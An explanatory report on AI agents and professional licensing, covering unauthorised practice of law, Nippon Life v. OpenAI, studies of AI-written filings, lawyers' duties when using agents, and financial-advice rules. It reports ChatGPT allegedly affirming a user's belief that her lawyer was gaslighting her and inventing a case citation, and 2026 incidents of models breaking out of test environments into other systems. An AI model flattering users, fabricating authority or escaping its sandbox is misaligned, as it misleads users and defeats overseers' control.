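AI developers chose most of their limits on biology themselves, but the main limit on legal help is much older and comes from government. Every US state allows only licensed people to practise law. Anyone else who does so commits the unauthorised practice of law, even if the work is good and the client is happy.

People may represent themselves in court. The dispute over AI is about how much legal help they may get from software that no state has licensed to practise law.

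### What licensing laws forbid

Some states once let almost anyone practise law. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), an 1842 New Hampshire law gave that right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana extended it to every voter in 1851. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a court paper because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The court explained that the rule protected litigants "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness" of pretended lawyers.

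The main reason for licensing is still that clients often can't judge legal work until it is too late to fix. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline from an adviser may find out only after losing their home. But licensing also shields lawyers from competition. In the late 1800s, lawyers began to lose business to corporations that did legal work outside court, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

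Definitions of practising law are broad. The Illinois Supreme Court's 1933 definition, as the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes it in a lawsuit against OpenAI, covers preparing court papers, managing a case and "in general, all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters. Read literally, it might cover informal advice, such as a neighbour's opinion about a parking fine.

Courts have narrowed such definitions by separating general legal information from advice on one person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, go on publishing *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he was writing for the public and not advising a particular client. In 1978 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service, could sell divorce forms and type in whatever her customers wrote down,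 but could not tell them which forms they needed or how to answer the questions.

### One tenancy question

Suppose a tenant in Chicago stopped paying rent when the heating broke, and the landlord has sent a notice ending the tenancy. The tenant asks an AI agent, "Can my landlord evict me?"

The agent could start by explaining that landlords generally have to keep a home fit to live in, and that a tenant can sometimes use a landlord's failure to do so as a defence. A library book might give the same explanation, and few people would call that practising law.

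If the tenant has connected an email account, the agent can also read the lease, the notice and the complaints about the heating, then tell the tenant that the notice gave too little time and that the defence looks strong. It is now applying the same legal rules to one person's facts. A person who did this for a stranger without a licence would already risk breaking the law in most states.

When the landlord sues, the agent drafts the tenant's answer. Choosing which defences to include may matter more than the wording, because a tenant can lose the right to raise a defence by leaving it out. Preparing court papers is also the first activity listed in the Illinois definition of practising law. The agent then submits the answer through the court's electronic filing system, reads the landlord's reply and starts on a response while the tenant is at work, so it is running the case even though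 the tenant is formally self-represented.

Along the way, the agent gained access to the tenant's documents and authority to act, both of which a plugin's connectors can supply in minutes, while its legal knowledge hardly changed. A developer could try to keep the agent from practising law by having it list the possible defences and letting the tenant choose, much as Brumbaugh's customers filled in their own answers. But an agent that asks "How many days did the notice give you?" and then adds or drops a defence based on the reply has arguably made the choice itself. Courts have faced a simpler form of this problem since the 1990s.

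### Programs that filled in the forms

Quicken Family Lawyer was a program that asked users questions and produced documents such as wills and leases. In January 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling it was unauthorised practice of law, because it adapted the documents to the user's answers instead of just printing blank forms. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law so that selling legal software is not the practice of law if the product states clearly that it does not replace a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then cancelled the ban on selling the program.

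An AI agent is software too, so a developer could argue that Texas requires only a clear warning. But legislators had form-filling programs in mind when they wrote the exception in 1999, and a court might hesitate to apply it to an agent that runs a lawsuit.

LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online, met the same objection in several states. In Missouri, a federal judge ruled in 2011 that the company could sell blank forms, but that a jury could find that preparing a document from a customer's answers was unauthorised practice. LegalZoom settled the case. South Carolina's Supreme Court accepted the company's document service in 2014. In North Carolina, the company ended a long dispute with the State Bar in 2015 by agreeing, among other things, to have a local lawyer review its templates.

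North Carolina's solution works because LegalZoom's staff wrote every template in advance, so a lawyer can read a template once and approve it for thousands of customers. An agent writes a new document for each customer, so a lawyer has no finished text to approve beforehand. A lawyer could review a plugin's skills, which are also written in advance, but could not tell from them what the agent will write for a particular tenant.

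The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged DoNotPay's advertising of "the world's first robot lawyer" without addressing whether the company needed a licence. The FTC alleged in 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalised in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and bars it from making such claims without evidence.

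The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about deceptive advertising, and the FTC did not have to show that DoNotPay had practised law. This approach is useful against exaggerated marketing, but it protects people less from a company that promises little. OpenAI argues in the Nippon case that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, approved her claim in 2019 for problems with her hands and elbows, but stopped the benefits in November 2021 after deciding that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She hired lawyers and sued. The two sides settled in January 2024. The insurer paid her, she gave up all claims over the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

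A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that the settlement ruled this out. According to Nippon's complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

ChatGPT drafted a motion, which she filed herself, arguing that the lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms. In February 2025, the judge refused to reopen the case, finding that she had simply changed her mind. She filed another 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the same case.

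The day before that ruling, she had filed a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to it. Over the next year she filed 44 motions and similar papers in the second case, along with 14 requests for the judge to accept supposed facts without proof, bringing the total across both cases to nearly 90 filings. One filing cited a decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, but Nippon found only unrelated employment cases at that citation. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT described it and gave the same false citation.

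These are one side's allegations. Nippon bases part of its claim that ChatGPT wrote the documents on how they look, including their scales-of-justice icons. However, Dela Torre herself described ChatGPT in a court paper as a tool for people "trying to navigate the legal system without the benefit of counsel".

Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and helping her abuse the court process. Nippon is seeking $10.3 million plus costs, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The order would matter far more to the public than the money, because ChatGPT gives the same kind of help to anyone who asks.

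#### The statute Nippon left out

Illinois has two laws on unauthorised practice. Nippon relies on the Attorney Act, a law from the 1800s under which no person may practise law without a licence from the state's Supreme Court. Nippon did not plead the 1917 Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit for a company that allegedly gives legal advice through a chatbot.

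The choice of statute could affect what the court decides. Under the Attorney Act, OpenAI can dispute whether software like ChatGPT can practise law. The 1917 law would focus more on what the company provides to its customers. If OpenAI wins only because the Attorney Act doesn't reach software, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law.

#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for dealing with bad arguments. OpenAI pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice.

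On the other two claims, OpenAI argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent the law requires. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI trained the program and monitored its use. Nippon has also cited OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

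Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice and then describing it as just a word predictor. The two positions are compatible, because a book of forms can help people without knowing anything. But a book cannot read a letter from someone's lawyer and tell them that the lawyer is manipulating them, as ChatGPT did. That answer was about one person's facts, so it traditionally counts as legal advice, even if the model only predicts words. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* makes the related argument that the underlying failure was in the product's design and had little to do with invented citations.

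Nippon's case is also awkward because licensing laws mainly protect clients, and here the complaint comes from the opponent of Dela Torre, who used ChatGPT. Dela Torre filed every document herself, so the case tests advice and drafting but not filing, the last step in the tenancy example. If an agent had submitted the papers, OpenAI would find it harder to say that everything was the user's own act.

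In its complaint, Nippon also emphasizes an October 2025 change to OpenAI's terms, which it describes as a new ban on using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that the change was mostly in wording and that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. A ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss would decide only whether Nippon's claims can go forward, so even if OpenAI lost the motion, the ruling would not establish that ChatGPT practises law.

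### How many complaints AI writes

Kalish reports that two studies found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, but the studies' own results are less clear-cut.

Shah and Levy (*Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, 2026) sampled 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Because the 2026 sample had only 200 complaints, the true share that year could plausibly be from 13% to 24%. The sample also mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people representing themselves, who are under-represented. Their share may well be higher than 18%, but the study didn't measure it.

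Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only self-represented plaintiffs, mainly in civil rights cases and a broad category of claims under other statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose (sentences of even length, words common in AI writing and a varied vocabulary) rather than using a commercial detector. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that also scored highly. That left 13.9% of the complaints written without a court template. This is an average over almost three years in which the rate was rising, so the share at the end was probably higher.

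Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on ordinary text. It flagged one of Shah and Levy's 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and a newer version flagged two of 20,100 older web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram contained no legal text, and that AI detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than others. The 800 older complaints largely answer the first objection but not the second, because lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints.

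Editing is a bigger problem for AI detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts and found that more than 96% of AI-written text escaped detection after software reworded it. The detector Pangram also flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that AI had only lightly edited. A flagged complaint could therefore come from a person who wrote every argument and asked ChatGPT to fix the grammar.

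The flags are good evidence that AI use is growing, but a judge shouldn't rely on one to decide who wrote a particular complaint. They are even less useful for deciding whether an AI agent practised law without a licence. A complaint can be flagged because a chatbot tidied up the English, which is not legal advice, and a chatbot that advises a person to sue may leave no trace in the complaint.

Over the same period, more people went to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law suggests other causes, such as rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, and notes that filings had been rising since 2021. AI still looks like a substantial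 cause, because the self-represented share was almost flat before ChatGPT and then rose by about three percentage points a year.

### New laws on chatbots, and England's shorter list

State legislators have begun to regulate chatbots that act as licensed professionals, starting with health. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Nevada passed a similar restriction for mental health care in 2025. In August 2025, Illinois went further and barred AI from providing therapy, whatever the product is called.

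If the law bans only posing as a lawyer, a chatbot that says it is not one can still draft the tenant's court papers. A ban on the legal work itself would stop the drafting, and might also stop much of the explanation if legislators defined legal work as broadly as the Illinois courts have.

When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The bill would let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In the Nippon case, Dela Torre would have a claim under the bill, but her insurer probably would not. Letting the user sue fits the purpose of licensing better than letting the user's opponent sue.

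In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, for money or not, unless the work is one of six activities reserved by the Legal Services Act 2007. These include speaking for someone in court, conducting litigation, and preparing certain documents about property or court proceedings. It is also a crime to pretend to be a solicitor.

An agent could therefore explain the law to an English tenant, read the lease, assess the defence and write to the landlord without doing reserved work. It would run into the restriction roughly when it prepared court documents or took over the case. English law thus restricts the agent at a later stage of a case than most American states do, when mistakes are harder to undo.

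A company can also use AI to do reserved work if the regulator authorises the company. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts, with named solicitors answerable for the results. The wider freedom in England leaves consumers less protected, because an unlicensed adviser may have no insurance and no professional body that can punish bad work.

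### Who gains and who loses from a ban

Dela Torre's story is a good argument for protecting the public, because she replaced a lawyer who had given her the right answer with a chatbot that agreed with her. People without legal training find it hard to notice bad advice, and even the best agent in *Legal Research Bench* fully answered fewer than half the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen employment cases in which judges warned or punished self-represented people over false or misstated precedents in AI-written court filings.

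Cohen-Sasson similarly found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints that had ended, compared with 53.6% of unflagged ones, although the flagged complaints cited more law. AI may have made weak claims look respectable, or encouraged people with weak claims to sue. The study can't separate these explanations.

Some of the burden falls on other people. Nippon estimates its costs at about $300,000. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025 the average federal court was handling more than two and a half times as many docket entries from the first six months of self-represented cases as before ChatGPT's release. The increase came from both more cases and more entries per case.

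The argument against a ban is that most people who use the chatbot would not otherwise hire a lawyer, and a flawed answer is often better than none. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. If a tenant with no lawyer files nothing, the landlord can win by default.

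Some evidence suggests that not all the extra cases are hopeless. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within six months rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, while dismissals grew at roughly the same pace as cases overall. More people got something, even though a self-represented person's chance of an outright win stayed below 1%. Cohen-Sasson's findings are less encouraging, but they come from comparing AI users with other people who managed to file, so they can't show what happened to people who would never have reached a court without AI.

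The evidence that AI mainly helps the poor is weaker. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. But the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew so much that the number with waivers probably rose by about 30%, if the waiver rates cover the same cases as Cohen-Sasson's filing counts.

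In many disputes, a ban would also restrict only one side. A landlord's or debt collector's lawyer could keep using a legal plugin, because a licensed person is responsible for the work, while the tenant or debtor would lose the only comparable help available. Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies already use AI to file debt claims in bulk, often against people who never respond.

Each argument is right about some users. The same kind of draft motion harmed Dela Torre, who already had sound advice, but could save a tenant with a good defence and a close deadline. A licensing law applies equally to both cases because it depends on the kind of work, regardless of what help the person would otherwise have had.

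The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* describes an assistant that the legal aid group Housing Court Answers built with New York University to help the city's tenants understand and use their rights. Lawmakers could let such tools explain the law and, under supervision, draft documents, and reserve the strictest rules for agents that file papers or run a case unsupervised. They could also require agents to ask early on whether the user has a lawyer and, if so, what the lawyer said.

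## What lawyers must check when an agent does their work

A lawyer can use an AI agent without raising the licensing problem, because a licensed person is responsible for the result. But the lawyer must follow the profession's conduct rules, and breaking them can end a career. Nearly every US state bases its rules on a model that the American Bar Association issued in 1983. According to Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), the rules apply to lawyers who write contracts or work inside a company as well as those who go to court.

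In July 2024 the association explained how these rules apply to generative AI. The law firm Akerman notes that agents have become much more common since then. The State Bar of California has reviewed how each duty applies to agents, at the direction of the state's Supreme Court (Mohebbi and Brewer, in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*).

### Competence and supervision

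Suppose a lawyer has to respond to a motion. With a chatbot, the lawyer pastes in the motion, gets a draft and decides what to do with it. An agent connected to the firm's files and email can choose which documents to read and which arguments to pursue, write the response, and perhaps send it.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the tools they use. For a chatbot, this mostly means knowing that it can invent or omit things. For an agent, lawyers also need to know what data it can reach and when it can act without a prompt, according to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They have to reassess this periodically because the model an agent runs on may change within months.

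The lawyer must also keep control of strategy, which is harder with an agent. If the agent drops a defence at an early step, the lawyer may get a polished draft with no sign that the defence existed. Early mistakes also carry into later steps. An agent that misreads the date on an email could build a whole argument about a missed deadline on that error.

Lawyers must supervise an agent differently from a chatbot because an agent can act as well as write. A chatbot's flawed draft has no effect until someone uses it. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, warns in *Agentic AI in legal settings* that an agent may contact a client, file a document or update a record before anyone has reviewed its reasoning. The lawyer therefore has to decide in advance which actions need approval. California's bar wants closer oversight of agents that have more freedom, and expects managers to set policies and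 train their staff. A partner's instructions don't excuse a junior lawyer who uses an agent in a way that breaks the rules.

### Confidentiality

A chatbot has access only to what the lawyer gives it, but an agent connected to a firm's email may be able to read every client's correspondence. Client information could then leak within the firm as well as outside it. Large firms sometimes act for competing companies and keep the two teams away from each other's files. An agent that could open both sets might use one client's negotiating position in a draft for the other, possibly without either team noticing. Thomson Reuters warns that one wrong permission could expose client data in this way repeatedly before anyone found out.

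California's bar tells lawyers to limit what an agent can open. They must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. They also need the client's informed consent before they put confidential information into any AI tool that poses a material risk to that information. They can't rely on the seller's marketing to judge the risk.

### Honesty to the court

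Lawyers must check every authority they cite, whether a chatbot, an agent or a trainee found it. California's bar adds that lawyers must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to the court.

Courts have written their own rules too. Since 1 June 2026, New York's state courts have let lawyers use AI in court papers without disclosing it, but lawyers must review the papers carefully, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). In Florida, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, as LaGrone (2026) reports in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*.

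Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. By November 2025 it held more than 500 decisions worldwide and was growing by several a day, so the total a year later is probably far higher. Many of the decisions concern people without lawyers, and the database doesn't include invented cases that no one spotted.

A court's mildest response is a warning. A federal judge in Florida called one company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst" and warned its in-house lawyers about misusing chatbots (Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse*). In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. In 2025, two firms in a California case had to pay about $31,000 towards the other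 side's costs. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer over at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

*Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, shows how invented cases can get past several lawyers at a large firm. In May 2025 a lawyer at the firm, Butler Snow, drafted two routine motions in defense of the state's former prisons chief. A colleague, Matthew Reeves, wanted more support for some familiar legal points, so he asked ChatGPT for cases and added them without looking them up. The first lawyer filed the motions without checking the added cases. The head of the practice group, whose name was also on the motions, had not checked the cases either.

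The prisoner's lawyers searched for the cases and could not find them. In July Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three defence lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not think a fine was enough, because earlier fines had not stopped other lawyers. Butler Snow already required approval before anyone used AI for legal research, but the policy did not help because each of the other two lawyers trusted a colleague's work.

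A similar failure happened at the law firm Pinsent Masons, where a junior lawyer used AI to prepare a court application without the responsible lawyers' knowledge. The judge could read the chat transcript, which contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources, according to the Law Gazette. Anthropic's contract-review skill depends on the same kind of reminder.

### Billing

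A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent instructing an agent and checking its work, but not for time the agent saved. If a contract review used to take five hours and now takes one hour of checking, the client pays for one hour. New York's bar association takes the same view and also tells lawyers not to charge for learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

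Agents complicate billing because they can work unattended for hours and may run up separate charges. California's bar treats a general subscription as an office cost, like a library. A lawyer may pass on a charge for one client's matter if the fee agreement allows it, but may not mark it up without the client's written consent.

These rules affect how much checking a client gets. Lawyers earn more by checking for longer if they bill by the hour, and by checking less if they charge a fixed fee. California's bar suggests fixed fees as one way to reflect savings from AI in the price, so a client who accepts a fixed fee should ask what review it includes.

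### Florida's proposed bans and New York's guidelines

Under the Florida Bar's proposed advisory opinion, an agent should never take a deposition (questioning a witness under oath before trial), negotiate a claim or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, as Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. A lawyer would also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer.

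The opinion is still a proposal. An ethics committee is due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026. If the committee approves it, the final vote will probably come in the spring.

New York's guidelines are further along, since the state bar association's House of Delegates approved them on 31 October. One aim is to help "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands", according to Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*. The guidelines cover every use of AI, from advertising to free legal work. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups the guideline on agents with those on supervising junior lawyers and outside suppliers.

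Florida's bar would name tasks that an agent may never do, while New York's seems to treat agents as a matter of supervision. The difference could matter when an agent exchanges settlement offers with an insurer by email and a lawyer approves each message. Florida's proposal, read strictly, would forbid this. California's guidance might allow it, because it bars an agent from representing a client only when there is no meaningful supervision and review.

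Florida's bans on specific tasks are easy to follow, but most of a lawyer's work falls under the vaguer ban on tasks that need judgment. Choosing which of 10,000 emails to show a partner takes some judgment, and firms already use software for it. The committee would help lawyers more if it said how much human involvement makes such work acceptable.

Neither document changes the conduct rules. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* describes the New York guidelines as guidance on existing duties. New York's association is voluntary and does not discipline anyone, but every Florida lawyer has to belong to the Florida Bar, which investigates and prosecutes misconduct. Lawyers there will probably take even an advisory opinion seriously.

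### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

Florida's proposal would also have lawyers warn clients that their own AI chats may not be private. Two legal protections may not cover these chats. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to show the other side confidential discussions with their lawyer. Work-product protection covers material that a person or their lawyer prepares for a lawsuit.

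In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had discussed his case with a publicly available AI program without asking his lawyer first. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that neither protection applied. Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues (2026), in *Attorney Professionalism Forum*, set out his reasons. Privilege failed on all three of its requirements:

- The program was not a lawyer.
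- The chats were not confidential, because the program warned users that it collected what they typed for training.
- The defendant was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer, and the program stated that it did not give any.

Work-product protection failed because the defendant's lawyers had not asked for the material and it did not reflect their strategy.

A week earlier, a federal court in Michigan held in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which involved a woman representing herself, that a person loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. The two rulings are compatible because *Warner* concerned how someone might lose the protection, and the material in *Heppner* never qualified for it.

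A law firm's own agent is in a better position than the chatbot in *Heppner* because the firm can get a contract that bars the developer from training on its data, and a lawyer directs the work. Syracuse and colleagues caution that the AI company can still "hear" what users type even in a private version. That access alone can't be decisive, because email providers can also technically read their customers' messages, and courts don't usually treat email as unprotected for that reason. But *Heppner* did not settle whether a firm's use of an agent is protected, since the defendant had acted alone.

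Clients already risk losing privilege when they share legal documents with a chatbot. In the Nippon case, Dela Torre allegedly uploaded her lawyer's letter to ChatGPT. Under the reasoning in *Heppner*, her opponent might have been able to demand both the letter and the chat. Under the third reason in *Heppner*, a statement that a chatbot does not give legal advice also weakens the user's claim to privilege, though it may help the developer against a claim of unlicensed practice.

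Syracuse and colleagues recommend dealing with this in the engagement letter. Their sample wording bars lawyer and client from using AI to record or summarise their conversations without consent.

### Whether rule-breaking by general agents should worry law firms

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (Legal Futures, 2026), Tom Sorell, a philosopher at Warwick University, and two colleagues ask whether this has lessons for lawyers. They argue that developers have not made following rules a priority when training general models to complete tasks. Many lawyers now use the same models with a plugin or a few skills added.

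One example is Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who taught Claude his own way of handling company sales. The night before one sale was due to close, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms. Claude compared the demands with the existing documents within minutes and found that two contradicted facts the buyer had already confirmed, and that a third would have weakened the buyer's own protection. Shapiro values the method partly because it involves nobody else at his firm, but this also means no junior lawyer is there to notice if Claude departs from a rule.

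The incidents are a poor guide to legal work because they came from cybersecurity tests in which the models were supposed to attack something. Anthropic says one of the most serious happened in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute that ran with cybersecurity safeguards off. An agent that compares contracts isn't trying to attack anything and usually lacks the tools to do so.

But an agent could break a lawyer's rules without hacking anything. Legal ethics consists largely of limits on how a lawyer may win, and software often doesn't enforce them. For example, a lawyer generally may not directly contact an opponent who has a lawyer, but any email program will send the message. An agent that treats limits as obstacles to finishing its task could therefore do harm with ordinary permissions. Sorell's worry is reasonable for agents that can send messages or open other clients' files,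 but much less so for agents that only write drafts.

The lack of known incidents in law firms is not very reassuring. Bajina's *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* reports that in April 2026 the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, found no evidence that lawyers were using agents. The main legal products from OpenAI and Microsoft came out only that autumn.

### How much human review can catch

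Nearly every rule above relies on a lawyer to review the agent's work. An invented case is the easiest error to find, because the lawyer only has to check whether the case exists. Missing arguments are more common than invented cases in tests of legal research, and a reviewer can't find them by checking what the draft says. To notice that a draft omits the controlling case, the lawyer has to know the case already or do the research again.

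Fluent writing makes an agent's mistakes harder to spot. When a partner reviews a trainee's memo, clumsy passages often show where the trainee was unsure, and the partner can ask about them. An agent's draft may read equally well where it is right and where it is wrong. Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) argues that much supervision of AI work still resembles supervision from before AI.

There are few good measurements of how often lawyers catch such errors, but an experiment in medicine shows that expertise alone does not keep reviewers from being misled by wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For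 the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Lawyers have more time and can look up sources, so they may do better.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 of every 100 drafts at a firm contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 80% of these, six still reach clients or courts, and if they catch only half, 15 do.

Better review takes longer. If, to use invented figures again, a brief takes ten hours to write by hand and six to check properly, the agent saves four hours. A one-hour skim would save nine, so a firm under pressure on price has an obvious reason to choose it. The skimmed brief will usually look as good as the properly checked one.

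Lawyers can review an agent's draft more effectively if they list the main issues and authorities before opening it. They can then spot what is missing, instead of being led by what the agent included. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) raises the problem of lawyers answering for judgements they never reasoned through, and making the list helps with this too. It works best for routine contracts, where the same short list serves every time. For an unusual lawsuit, making the list may be most of the work.

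## Financial advice from AI agents

Finance regulators license companies as well as people, so a company that gives advice through software can register like any other adviser. Online services called robo-advisers have done so since about 2010. The customer answers questions about income, goals and attitude to risk, and a program chooses a portfolio. It is less clear when a general AI agent is giving investment advice, and who needs the licence if it is.

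### The American test for an investment adviser

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a person or company in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Securities include shares, bonds and funds. Advice about securities includes telling someone which fund to hold in a pension, but not telling them to pay off a credit card.

The other two parts of the test are harder to apply to a general agent. Users pay for a product that also writes emails and plans holidays, so the AI company could argue that nobody pays it for investment advice. In 1987, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, wrote that any economic benefit can count as pay and that advice need not be a company's main business. On that view, an AI company whose agent recommends particular funds to thousands of subscribers might well be an adviser. But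 the staff wrote this long before chatbots, and a court would not have to agree.

The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial magazines. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after several criminal convictions but kept selling investment newsletters. The Supreme Court ruled that he could continue, because every subscriber got the same impersonal commentary. New York's highest court had protected Norman Dacey's book on probate for a similar reason. An agent that recommends purchases based on a user's accounts is much less like a newsletter.

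A registered adviser must learn enough about a client's finances and goals to give suitable advice (the duty of care), and must disclose conflicts of interest and not put their own interests ahead of the client's (the duty of loyalty). Advisers must also keep records, publish their fees and disciplinary history, and let examiners inspect their work. The SEC's examiners still treat the two duties as a priority, especially for ordinary investors, according to White & Case's *New priorities for 2026*.

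### Guidance, targeted support and personal advice in Britain

British rules distinguish three kinds of help, including guidance and personal advice. Anyone may give guidance, which explains the options without recommending a particular investment. Personal advice is a recommendation to one person based on their circumstances. Only a firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, may give personal advice as a business, and the advice must be suitable.

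Targeted support lies between the two. Authorised firms have been able to offer it since 6 April 2026 (Freshfields, *FCA finalises targeted support rules*). The firm makes a recommendation to a group of consumers that it has defined in advance (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA update on advice guidance boundary review*, 2026). For example, a pension provider might suggest smaller withdrawals to every customer who is likely to run out of money by 75, without having to study each customer's full finances first.

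### One pension question in three versions

Suppose a 58-year-old asks an AI agent, "Should I move my pension out of shares before I retire?"

In the first version, the agent explains in general terms that shares tend to grow more over long periods but can fall sharply, so people close to retirement often move some money into bonds. It adds that someone who plans to leave their pension invested for another 20 years has less reason to. This is guidance rather than advice in Britain, and it probably isn't investment advice in the United States either, since the agent has not recommended any security to this saver.

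In the second version, the saver has connected some accounts to the agent. The agent finds £180,000 in a share fund, little cash and a mortgage that runs until the saver is 67, and recommends moving 40% of the pension into a named bond fund. An American company could hardly rely on *Lowe*, because the recommendation is personal. Whether the company must register would depend on the unsettled questions about pay and business.

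In Britain, the second version looks like personal advice, but whether the FCA regulates it depends on the product. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. One company could therefore need a licence to make a recommendation that another could make without one. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports complaints from authorised firms that they can't offer help this personal as targeted support, while AI companies face no equivalent rules.

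Plugins make the FCA's distinction hard to apply. A saver can add a wealth-management plugin to a general agent in minutes, and the result is close to a purpose-built advice tool. The AI company could say it supplied only a general agent, and the plugin's author could say it supplied only text files for professionals.

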